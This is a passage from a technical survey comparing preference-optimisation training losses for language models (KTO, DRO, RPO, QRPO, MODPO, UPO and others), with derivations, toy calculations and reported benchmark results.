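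Wang and colleagues support their formula with a proof based on the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ with sums $a$ and $b$, the inequality is $\sum_i a_i\log(a_i/b_i)\ge a\log(a/b)$, with equality only when every ratio $a_i/b_i$ is the same. They apply it to the penalised reward objective to show that the best policy satisfies $\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{\lambda}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for some constant $\lambda$, and therefore $r=\hat r_\theta+\beta\log\lambda$. They then take the special case $\lambda=1$.

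The inequality is sound, but it does not justify that last step. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so $\lambda$ must equal $Z(x)$, and the paper's appendix derives a more general form of this relation. The paper also argues that $Z(x)$ is exactly 1 when the reward has the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is true of any implicit reward, but a rater's score does not have that form. Any explicit reward can be shifted so that $Z(x)=1$, but finding the right shift for a prompt requires computing $Z(x)$.

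In practice, UNA normalises the rewards to put explicit and implicit rewards on a common scale, though the paper gives no formula for this. Subtracting a constant from every reward is equivalent to using that constant as an estimate of $\beta\log Z$. If the toy rewards are centred on zero, at 0.5 and −0.5, $\log Z$ drops from 0.62 to 0.12 and matching gives $p\approx0.714$, which removes most of the error. But no single constant suits every prompt, since the correct shifts for the hard and easy problems above were 0.54 and 0.999.

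UNA nevertheless did well in the tests in its own paper. The tests used four base models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline model, Mistral's length-corrected win rate was 3.67% with DPO, 4.46% with KTO, 7.41% with UNA on binary labels and 8.78% with UNA on scores. Llama's win rates, in the same order, were 2.09%, 4.17%, 3.96% and 7.87%. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, UNA on scores raised Qwen's result from 42.27 to 53.46, while DPO lowered it to 40.21.

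Two details weaken the case that the scores themselves produced these gains. First, the score runs used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, six times that of the other methods. Wang and colleagues chose this rate in a search, but the score-trained models may still have just moved further from their starting point. Second, binary UNA, which used the same learning rate as DPO and KTO, gave much less consistent results. KTO beat it on IFEval for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and binary UNA lowered Qwen's score on hard mathematics problems from 29.46 to 25.38.

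### KTO: good and bad labels around a reference point

Thumbs-up labels raise a further problem for matching. If users approve of 90% of what a product writes, cross-entropy sets a target of $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ for a typical response. But no policy can raise the probability of nearly everything it might say. A loss for binary labels therefore needs to compare each response with what is usual.

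Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took theirs from prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, their sensitivity fades as the gain or loss grows, and losses weigh more than equal gains. KTO applies this to the implicit reward, with a logistic curve in place of the original power function, which was numerically unstable:

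$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z_0\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Developers can adjust the two weights when one kind of label is much more common than the other. The reference point $z_0$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This product equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses.

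Later papers disagree about whether KTO drops the partition function, estimates it from samples, or assumes one value for all prompts. The algebra helps settle this. At the optimal policy, $\hat r=r-\beta\log Z$ for every response, so subtracting the policy's average implicit reward on the same prompt removes $\beta\log Z$ and leaves $r$ minus the policy's average reward. In the toy case, $z_0$ is 0.111, and the two implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 become 0.27 and −0.73, which are 1 and 0 minus the average reward of 0.731. A reference point computed for each prompt would therefore cancel the partition function. But as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes it, KTO averages the KL divergence over all prompts, so hard and easy prompts share one value of $z_0$.

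KTO's target also differs from $\pi^*$. Suppose a share $q$ of users approve of a response, and hold $z_0$ fixed. With equal weights, the expected loss is linear in $\sigma(\hat r_\theta-z_0)$, so it pushes $\hat r_\theta$ up without limit if $q>0.5$ and down without limit if $q<0.5$. Cross-entropy would stop at the log-odds of $q$. However, KTO's gradient with respect to $\hat r_\theta$ shrinks far from the reference point. Its size peaks at 0.25 times the weight when $\hat r_\theta=z_0$ and falls to 0.045 times the weight at a distance of 3. A mislabelled response therefore has little influence if the policy already places it far from $z_0$ on the side opposite its label, whereas DPO gives the largest weights to the pairs it orders most wrongly.

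Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Even an offline version of PPO with made-up rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama 30B. These results suggest that binary labels contain much of the information in preference pairs. KTO did less well in later comparisons, including NVIDIA's controlled tests, where it ranked below DPO.

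### DRO: learning the constant

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) treats the missing constant as something to learn. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, add a second network, $V_\varphi(x)$, which reads the prompt and predicts $\beta\log Z(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\theta,\varphi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V_\varphi(x)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

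As before, $\mu$ is the distribution that the recorded responses came from. On the toy prompt, both errors are zero only when $V=0.62$ and $p=0.731$. More generally, Richemond and colleagues prove that the true policy and the true constant are the unique minimum if the data cover exactly the responses that the reference can produce.

They also work out what happens when $V$ is wrong and stays fixed. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average of $r-\hat r_\theta$ over the data, which is the best value for the current policy. The trained policy then satisfies

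$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=r(x,y)-V(x)-\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\big(\bar V(x)-V(x)\big)$$

Setting $V=0$ gives UNA's squared-error loss, and the formula then reproduces the compromise at 0.66. In this case $\bar V$ is 0.55, so the last term subtracts 0.73 from the reward of $y_1$ but only 0.38 from that of $y_2$. This shrinks the gap between the rewards from 1 to 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66.

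The ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ also explains why UNA's wrong constant does less harm online. When the policy itself generates the training responses, the ratio is 1 for every response, so the last term is the same for all of them and cannot change their order or spacing. The constant then acts like the baseline in REINFORCE, affecting the noise in the updates but not their average direction. When Wang and colleagues compared UNA online with PPO, the results were close, and UNA took 6.5 hours for 20,000 steps, compared with 8 hours for PPO.

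Learning $V$ can fail when every prompt in a log has only one response, because a sufficiently flexible value network can set $V_\varphi(x)$ equal to the recorded reward. The loss is then zero while the policy still equals the reference, so the policy learns nothing. DRO works on such data only if the value network cannot memorise each reward and has to generalise from one prompt to another. The DRO experiments used UltraFeedback, a set of responses with quality ratings in which a prompt could appear with several responses, so they do not show how DRO would perform on a log of single responses.

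Those experiments used T5, a family of Google language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and PaLM 2 as the judge. With the smaller model, DRO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 78.9% of comparisons and KTO beat it in 67.5%. With the larger model, the figures were 81.5% and 78.2%. In direct comparisons, DRO beat KTO 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger. KTO's penalty strength was tuned but DRO's was not. However, KTO was trained only on good-or-bad labels, based on whether each score was above its batch average, while DRO was trained on the scores themselves, so some of DRO's advantage may have come from richer data.

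A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the constant by replacing the separate value for each prompt with one value shared by the whole batch. This lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1% after 10,000 steps. Most of the improvement remained, which helps to explain how UNA can perform well despite its bias. Sharing one network between the policy and the value function had a larger effect, lowering the win rate to about 56%.

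Richemond and colleagues also tried removing the value network. Replacing $V$ with its best value for the current policy turns the loss into half the variance of $r-\hat r_\theta$ across responses to the same prompt. Estimating this variance takes at least two responses per prompt, and with two the loss becomes a squared difference in which $Z(x)$ cancels. They also tried taking the variance across different prompts, which needs only one response per prompt. This version improved on the starting model but performed worse than the version with a value network.

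### RPO: matching differences

NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) starts from that two-response form and uses the margin of victory, which DPO discards. The loss in Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\mathbb{D}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\;\big\|\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big]\Big]$$

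The number $\eta$ rescales the explicit rewards, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance. One option is half the squared difference, $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$. The other turns each gap into a choice probability with $\sigma$ and takes the KL divergence between the two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(b)$ and one with probability $\sigma(a)$:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

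Both distances are zero when the implicit gap equals the explicit one. On the toy prompt with $\eta=1$, both therefore give 0.731.

Several familiar losses correspond to particular distances and target gaps.

| Method | Distance | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL between choice probabilities | infinite |
| cDPO (DPO for noisy labels) | KL between choice probabilities | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, if labels are correct with probability $c$ |
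| IPO | squared | the same constant for every pair |
| Reward distillation | squared | the scaled difference in scores |

The first row follows from the formula. An infinite target makes $\sigma(b)=1$, so the second term vanishes and leaves $-\log\sigma(a)$, which is the DPO loss. DPO thus sets an infinite target gap for every recorded win, so its loss never stops widening the margin. If 10% of the labels are wrong, cDPO has a target gap of 2.2 and stops widening the margin there. SimPO fits only loosely, because Sun and colleagues have to drop its margin and give it a reference whose log-probability is proportional to response length. They acknowledge that this reference is not a valid probability distribution.

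Reward distillation, in the last row, comes from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024). The developer trains a reward model or uses an existing one, scores both responses in each pair with it, and trains the policy to reproduce the difference between the scores. REBEL, a method first proposed for repeated rounds of training, uses the same regression.

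RPO's advantage over DPO is clearest when pairs have different margins. For one pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1 and another scoring 0.51 and 0.49, RPO with $\eta=10$ sets target gaps of 8 and 0.2, which correspond to choice probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.55. RPO therefore treats the clear pair almost as DPO would and keeps the policy near the reference on the close pair. With the squared distance, multiplying $\eta$ by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so $\eta$ is redundant. With the KL distance, $\eta$ and $\beta$ also determine how much a large margin counts compared with a small one, so NVIDIA tuned both.

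RPO extends to $K$ responses per prompt. In the squared version, each implicit reward has the average of the others subtracted from it, and so does each explicit reward. Any constant that the responses share, including $\beta\log Z$, disappears. Write $R_k=\eta\,r(x,y_k)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)$ for the score of response $k$ after the penalty. A gradient step on this loss is then

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

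With $\eta=1$ and responses freshly sampled from the policy, this is the RLOO update up to a constant factor. Regression towards a known reward and reinforcement learning therefore give the same update, up to that factor, when the data are online and the distance is squared. With recorded responses, the formula stays the same but no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's expected reward, because the responses were not sampled from the policy.

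Cancelling $Z(x)$ has two drawbacks. RPO needs at least two scored responses to the same prompt, so it cannot use a thumbs-up on a single response. It also shares DPO's weakness with unrecorded responses. The earlier policy that puts probability 0.9 on a third, unrecorded response has implicit rewards of −1.92 and −2.92 on the recorded pair, so its RPO loss is zero. DRO can fail in the same way, since its loss is also zero if its value network outputs 2.92. With the true constant, both implicit rewards would be 2.3 below their targets.

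### QRPO: changing the reward so that Z is known

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) replaces the reward so that the constant $Z(x)$ is known. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) start by observing that $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. Estimating that average from samples rarely works, because a few very high rewards dominate it. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate takes more than $10^{40}$ samples per prompt.

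QRPO therefore scores each response by its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

A response that beats 90% of the reference's answers has a quantile reward of 0.9. When the original rewards are continuous, the quantile rewards of the reference's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The partition function is then a simple integral with one value for all prompts, and the loss follows:

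$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77, so only responses in the top 23% of the reference's output gain probability. A response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.7 times as likely, and one at the median falls to about 7% of its original probability. The optimal policy behaves roughly like drawing $1/\beta+1$ responses (11 here) from the reference and keeping the best.

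The developer still has to estimate the quantiles, but needs far fewer samples. Before training, the developer generates some reference responses to each prompt, scores them and calculates the fraction that the recorded response equals or beats. With 10 reference responses, the standard error of this estimate is 0.16 at the median and 0.095 at the 90th percentile.

Using quantile rewards changes the goal. On the toy prompt, $y_1$ has a quantile reward of 1 and $y_2$ has 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the optimal probability of $y_1$ falls from 0.731 to 0.62. The formula for $Z_q$ also fails here, because the quantile rewards are not uniformly distributed when the original reward has only two values. For rewards with fewer than about ten values, Matrenok and colleagues propose estimating how often each value occurs and computing $Z_q$ as a sum over the values, but they tested only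 rewards that are close to continuous. Thumbs-up records present a more basic difficulty, because QRPO needs scores for new responses from the reference policy, and getting those scores from a log of user clicks requires training a reward model on it.

The main experiments trained Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, with 225 models per method. ArmoRM, a reward model designed to avoid favoring long answers, supplied the scores for all four methods. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

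| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO performed best on Llama and matched the best competing method on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, it raised Llama's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

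The extra information in scores does not seem to explain these results. REBEL, which regresses on the full difference between scores, trailed DPO in three of the four rows and on LeetCode. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile could only be 1 if the recorded response was at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. The best Llama result in the table therefore came from what was effectively a binary label with a sensible point of comparison and a known constant. Scores did help reduce length bias. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, and this bias was much weaker under QRPO and REBEL.

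A known constant should also stop the policy from drifting to unrecorded responses, since each recorded response has a fixed target. With $\beta=0.1$, this worked as intended, and preferred responses (average quantile 0.91) gained probability while rejected ones (0.45) lost it. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, both lost probability. The best chat results came from a $\beta$ of 0.0003. At that value, training lowers the probability of every response below roughly the 99.8th percentile and depends on the freed probability going to good responses. Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they advise against such a small $\beta$ when a model has to handle many kinds of tasks.

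### Which signal dominates a mixture

Once every record has a loss on the same implicit reward, a developer can add the losses together, but the balance between the signals depends on their scales. The implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the gradient of a squared error is proportional to its target. A rating of 4 therefore produces a gradient four times as large as a thumbs-up coded as 1. If two sources set targets of 4 and 1 for the same response with equal weight, the policy's implicit reward settles at 2.5. A source with ten times as many records also has ten times the weight unless the developer corrects for it.

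Scale also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, since multiplying a reward by 5 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 5. On the toy prompt, a reward gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.731, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. When two reward sources share one $\beta$, the one with the wider range therefore has a weaker effective penalty and will move the policy further from the reference.

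Different loss functions can also conflict. Suppose one pair contributes both a DPO term and a squared term, $(z-1)^2$, where $z$ is the margin. The DPO term always favors a wider margin, but its slope is never steeper than 1, while the squared term's slope gets steeper as the margin moves away from 1. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest at a margin of 1.12, close to the squared term's own minimum of 1. If the squared term has a tenth of the DPO term's weight, the minimum moves to 1.74.

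Noise requires a different correction, which is to weight each source in inverse proportion to its variance. If two sources measure the same target with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5, their plain average has an error of 0.25, which is worse than using the better source alone. Weighting them 25 to 1 brings the error just below 0.1. Subtracting scores also adds noise, since the difference between two independently noisy scores has a standard error 1.4 times that of each score. This is a reason to prefer a learned or known constant to RPO's subtraction when the scores are noisy and the constant is accurate.

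Putting all signals on a common scale does not reduce noise and can make it worse. DRO standardised its rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset, and QRPO ranks the rewards on each prompt and spreads them evenly from 0 to 1. After either step, random scores would have the same spread as perfectly accurate ones. QRPO's ranking also turns tiny differences between near-identical answers into large ones. A developer therefore has to estimate each source's reliability separately, for example by checking a sample of its labels against careful human judgements, and set the weights accordingly.

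There is little direct evidence on mixtures. Wang and colleagues added binary labels from HelpSteer3, a later dataset, to the HelpSteer2 scores. Adding the labels raised Mistral's IFEval result from 37.25 to 51.28 and Qwen's from 53.46 to 64.14, but lowered Llama's from 35.13 to 27.61 and Gemma's from 29.80 to 27.54. Qwen also lost four points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but gained eight on hard mathematics. The mixture introduced new data as well as a new kind of label, so the gains cannot be attributed to combining signals. The losses show that adding a second signal can hurt even when both fit the same objective.

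## Adding rewards that the preference data do not express

Preference records show what users and labellers liked, but a developer often wants something more. A tutoring service for children, for example, needs answers that children can read. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, turned this wish into an auxiliary reward, a known score for a property the developer wants. They used standard readability formulas to estimate the school grade $g(y)$ that a reader needs to follow a response, and defined

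$$R_{\mathrm{read}}(x,y)=\min\Big(\max\Big(\frac{9-g(y)}{5},\,0\Big),\,1\Big)$$

A response at a 4th-grade reading level or below earns a reward of 1, and one at a 9th-grade level or above earns 0. Software can compute this reward for any response, so the developer needs no labels.

The recorded preferences may conflict with the added rewards. In the three public datasets that Badrinath and colleagues used, the preferred response was harder to read than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs, and a toxicity classifier rated it less safe in 22.2%. Training on preferences alone made answers harder to read, raising their average grade level across five models from 7.60 to 8.68 with DPO and to 9.09 with KTO.

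Let $r_p$ be the unknown reward behind the preferences, $R$ the known auxiliary reward and $\alpha$ its weight. The developer's goal is then

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_p(x,y)+\alpha R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r_p(x,y)+\alpha R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The solution has the same form as before, with the combined reward in the exponent. The difficulty is that we observe $r_p$ only through comparisons between pairs of responses, while $R$ gives a number for each response.

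### MODPO: a margin inside the preference loss

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced, repeats the DPO derivation with the combined reward. Taking logarithms of $\pi^*$ and solving for the unknown part gives

$$r_p(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha R(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

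The recorded preferences follow $r_p$ alone, so this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The partition function cancels as it did for DPO, and the difference in auxiliary reward remains as a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big],\qquad u=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\alpha\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues write the combined reward as $w\,r_p+(1-w)R$. Dividing by $w$ gives the form used here, with $\alpha=(1-w)/w$ and a penalty of $\beta/w$.

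The minus sign in front of $\alpha$ moves the policy towards responses with higher $R$, though it can look wrong. Suppose labellers choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ 73.1% of the time, so the gap in $r_p$ is 1. Let $R$ measure readability and be 0 for $y_1$ and 1 for $y_2$, with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities. The combined rewards are 1 for $y_1$ and 2 for $y_2$, so the optimal policy gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.269. On pairs that $y_1$ won, $u$ is the implicit-reward gap plus 2. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)$ matches the labellers' 73.1%, which requires $u=1$. Because the margin already adds 2, the implicit-reward gap must be $-1$, which gives $y_1$ the optimal probability of 0.269.

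Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one model for each of several weightings of the two objectives and plotted the two rewards against each other. MODPO's curve was at least as good as that of RLHF on the weighted sum. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing to answer. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On a long-form question-answering task, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with RLHF.

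### When the label and the auxiliary reward disagree

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO breaks down when the two signals conflict. Their case rests on the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is always positive, so every record raises the labelled winner relative to the loser, even if the auxiliary reward strongly favours the loser. The more the auxiliary reward favours the loser, the larger $u$ becomes and the closer the weight gets to zero. Badrinath and colleagues conclude that MODPO then cannot optimise its objective at all.

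That conclusion overlooks the records in which $y_2$ won. At the start of training in the example above, records won by $y_1$ have $u=2$ and a weight of 0.119. They make up 73.1% of the data and push towards $y_1$ with a total force of 0.087. Records won by $y_2$ have $u=-2$ and a weight of 0.881. They make up only 26.9% of the data but push towards $y_2$ with a total force of 0.237, almost three times as much. Because the labels that contradict the auxiliary reward get so little weight, the policy moves towards $y_2$ until the forces balance at a gap of $-1$, which is the correct answer.

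In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues consider the limiting case, in which labels are random and favor either response with equal probability. Then $r_p$ is the same for both responses, and the loss is lowest when the implicit-reward gap equals $\alpha$ times the difference in $R$. The policy therefore learns the auxiliary reward exactly, even though the labels contain no information. They use this method to train on scores alone when they have no preference data.

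The objection does hold when the reverse order is missing, as it is in most datasets, which contain each pair only once. If $y_1$ won the only comparison, MODPO keeps widening the gap in its favour, though at first with a weight of 0.119 rather than DPO's 0.5. The auxiliary reward slows this error but cannot reverse it. Only similar pairs on other prompts, with the opposite label, can correct it. When a reward model labels the data by always picking the higher-scoring response, such pairs may never appear, because the labels lack the noise that Bradley-Terry assumes. A developer who has the reward model's scores can avoid the problem by adding $\alpha R$ to them and regressing on the combined difference, as RPO does.

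Badrinath and colleagues also argue that scores require fewer samples than comparisons. Learning a full ranking of $n$ responses takes on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons, as in sorting, but only $n$ scores. For 1,000 responses, that is about 8,500 comparisons or 1,000 scores. But any method sees only a tiny share of the possible responses, so we can conclude little from this about a real dataset. The stronger reason to use scores is that the auxiliary reward is already known for each response, and MODPO can apply it only through pairs.

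### UPO: weighted imitation beside the preference loss

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), which Badrinath and colleagues first called Hybrid Preference Optimization, gives the auxiliary reward a term of its own. The derivation starts by replacing $R$ with an advantage, $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$, where a small network $V$ estimates the auxiliary reward to expect on a prompt. Subtracting $V(x)$ shifts all responses to a prompt equally, so the optimal policy stays the same. It then factors into two parts:

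$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_r^*(y\mid x)\exp\big(r_p(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi_r^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\alpha A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy $\pi_r^*$ is the one that would be optimal if only the auxiliary reward mattered. At this point the developer could put $r_p$ into the Bradley-Terry formula, which would give MODPO's loss again. (The paper's appendix prints that formula with the two responses swapped. The correct one is $p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(u)$, with $y_1$ in place of $y_w$ and $y_2$ in place of $y_l$.) UPO instead leaves $r_p$ to an ordinary preference loss and pulls the policy towards $\pi_r^*$ with a KL term:

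$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_r^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)=\text{constant}-\sum_y\pi_r^*(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Inserting the formula for $\pi_r^*$ turns the sum into an average over responses from the reference policy, each weighted by $\exp(\alpha A/\beta)$. Badrinath and colleagues then drop the normalising constant and average over the recorded responses instead. With $\gamma$ as the weight of the new term, the loss is

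$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha A(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The preference loss can be DPO or KTO, and the main experiments use KTO because it doesn't need preference pairs. The second term is a supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight on each example, called advantage-weighted likelihood.

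The value network learns by expectile regression. Its loss is the squared error $(R-V)^2$, multiplied by $\tau$ when $V$ is below $R$ and by $1-\tau$ when it is above. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average reward. With $\tau=0.9$ and rewards of 0 and 1 equally common, $V$ settles at 0.9, close to the highest reward in the data.

In this example, one prompt has three equally common recorded responses, at grade levels 4, 6.5 and 9, and $V=0.5$. The target distribution, which minimises the imitation term alone, gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency times its weight.

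| | Grade 4 | Grade 6.5 | Grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward $R$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantage $A$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Weight at $\alpha/\beta=0.5$ | 1.28 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Target probability | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Weight at $\alpha/\beta=5$ | 12.2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Target probability | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Changing $V$ multiplies all three weights by the same factor, so it does not affect these targets, only how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ determines how selective the imitation is. The paper's code multiplies the advantage by 0.5, which corresponds to the milder case. It also divides each response's log-probability by its length, which the derivation does not do.

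### How far the proof covers the training loss

Badrinath and colleagues present a proof that their objective has $\pi^*$ as its optimum, but the proof is for a different objective from the one they train. The two objectives differ in the preference term, the direction of the KL divergence and how they treat the data.

The imitation term should average over responses sampled from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but it averages over the dataset instead. If the recorded responses have distribution $\mu$, the term pulls the policy towards $\mu\exp(\alpha A/\beta)$ rather than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\alpha A/\beta)$. These can differ greatly when people or other models wrote the responses. However, using the dataset has the benefit that the term penalises a policy that moves most of its probability to an unrecorded response, which DPO's loss does not. In the earlier three-response example, the average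 negative log-likelihood is 0.81 for the policy that gives the recorded pair probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and 3.11 for the policy that gives them 0.073 and 0.027. The supervised term in the original SLiC loss also penalises such a shift.

The proof uses the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r^*)$, while training uses the forward one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Let $\gamma'$ be the weight on the divergence, and treat the preference term as the bare expected reward, as the proof does. With the forward divergence, the optimum becomes

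$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\gamma'\,\pi_r^*(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r_p(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy reacts much less to large rewards than the exponential form does. Take two responses with equal probability under $\pi_r^*$, a gap of 5 in $r_p$ and $\gamma'=1$. The reverse divergence leaves the worse response 0.7% of the probability, and the forward divergence leaves it 9%.

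The preference term causes a further mismatch even if the reverse divergence is used throughout. KTO and DPO already hold the policy near the reference. If the preference term stands for the usual penalised objective, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_p]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma'\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r^*)$$

Expanding the last divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\alpha A/\beta]$ plus a constant, so the optimum is

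$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r_p(x,y)+\gamma'\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}{\beta+\gamma'}\Big)$$

With $\gamma'=\beta$, the two rewards have the intended proportions, but the penalty is twice as strong as intended, so the probability of $y_1$ in the MODPO example is 0.378 instead of 0.269. With $\gamma'=\beta/2$, the rewards cancel and the probability is 0.5. Changing $\gamma'$ therefore changes both the balance between the rewards and the distance from the reference. This calculation is a simplification, since KTO's optimum is not $\pi^*$ and adding two losses is different from adding the objectives they solve.

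Finally, the exponential weight in UPO's auxiliary term is never negative, so the term can only make the model imitate a poor response less strongly than a good one. Badrinath and colleagues say that UPO can raise or lower the probability of rejected responses independently of the preferred ones. But the auxiliary term lowers the probability of a poor response only if the dataset contains better responses to the same or similar prompts. If a toxic response is the only one recorded for its prompt, the term raises its probability, however low its reward.

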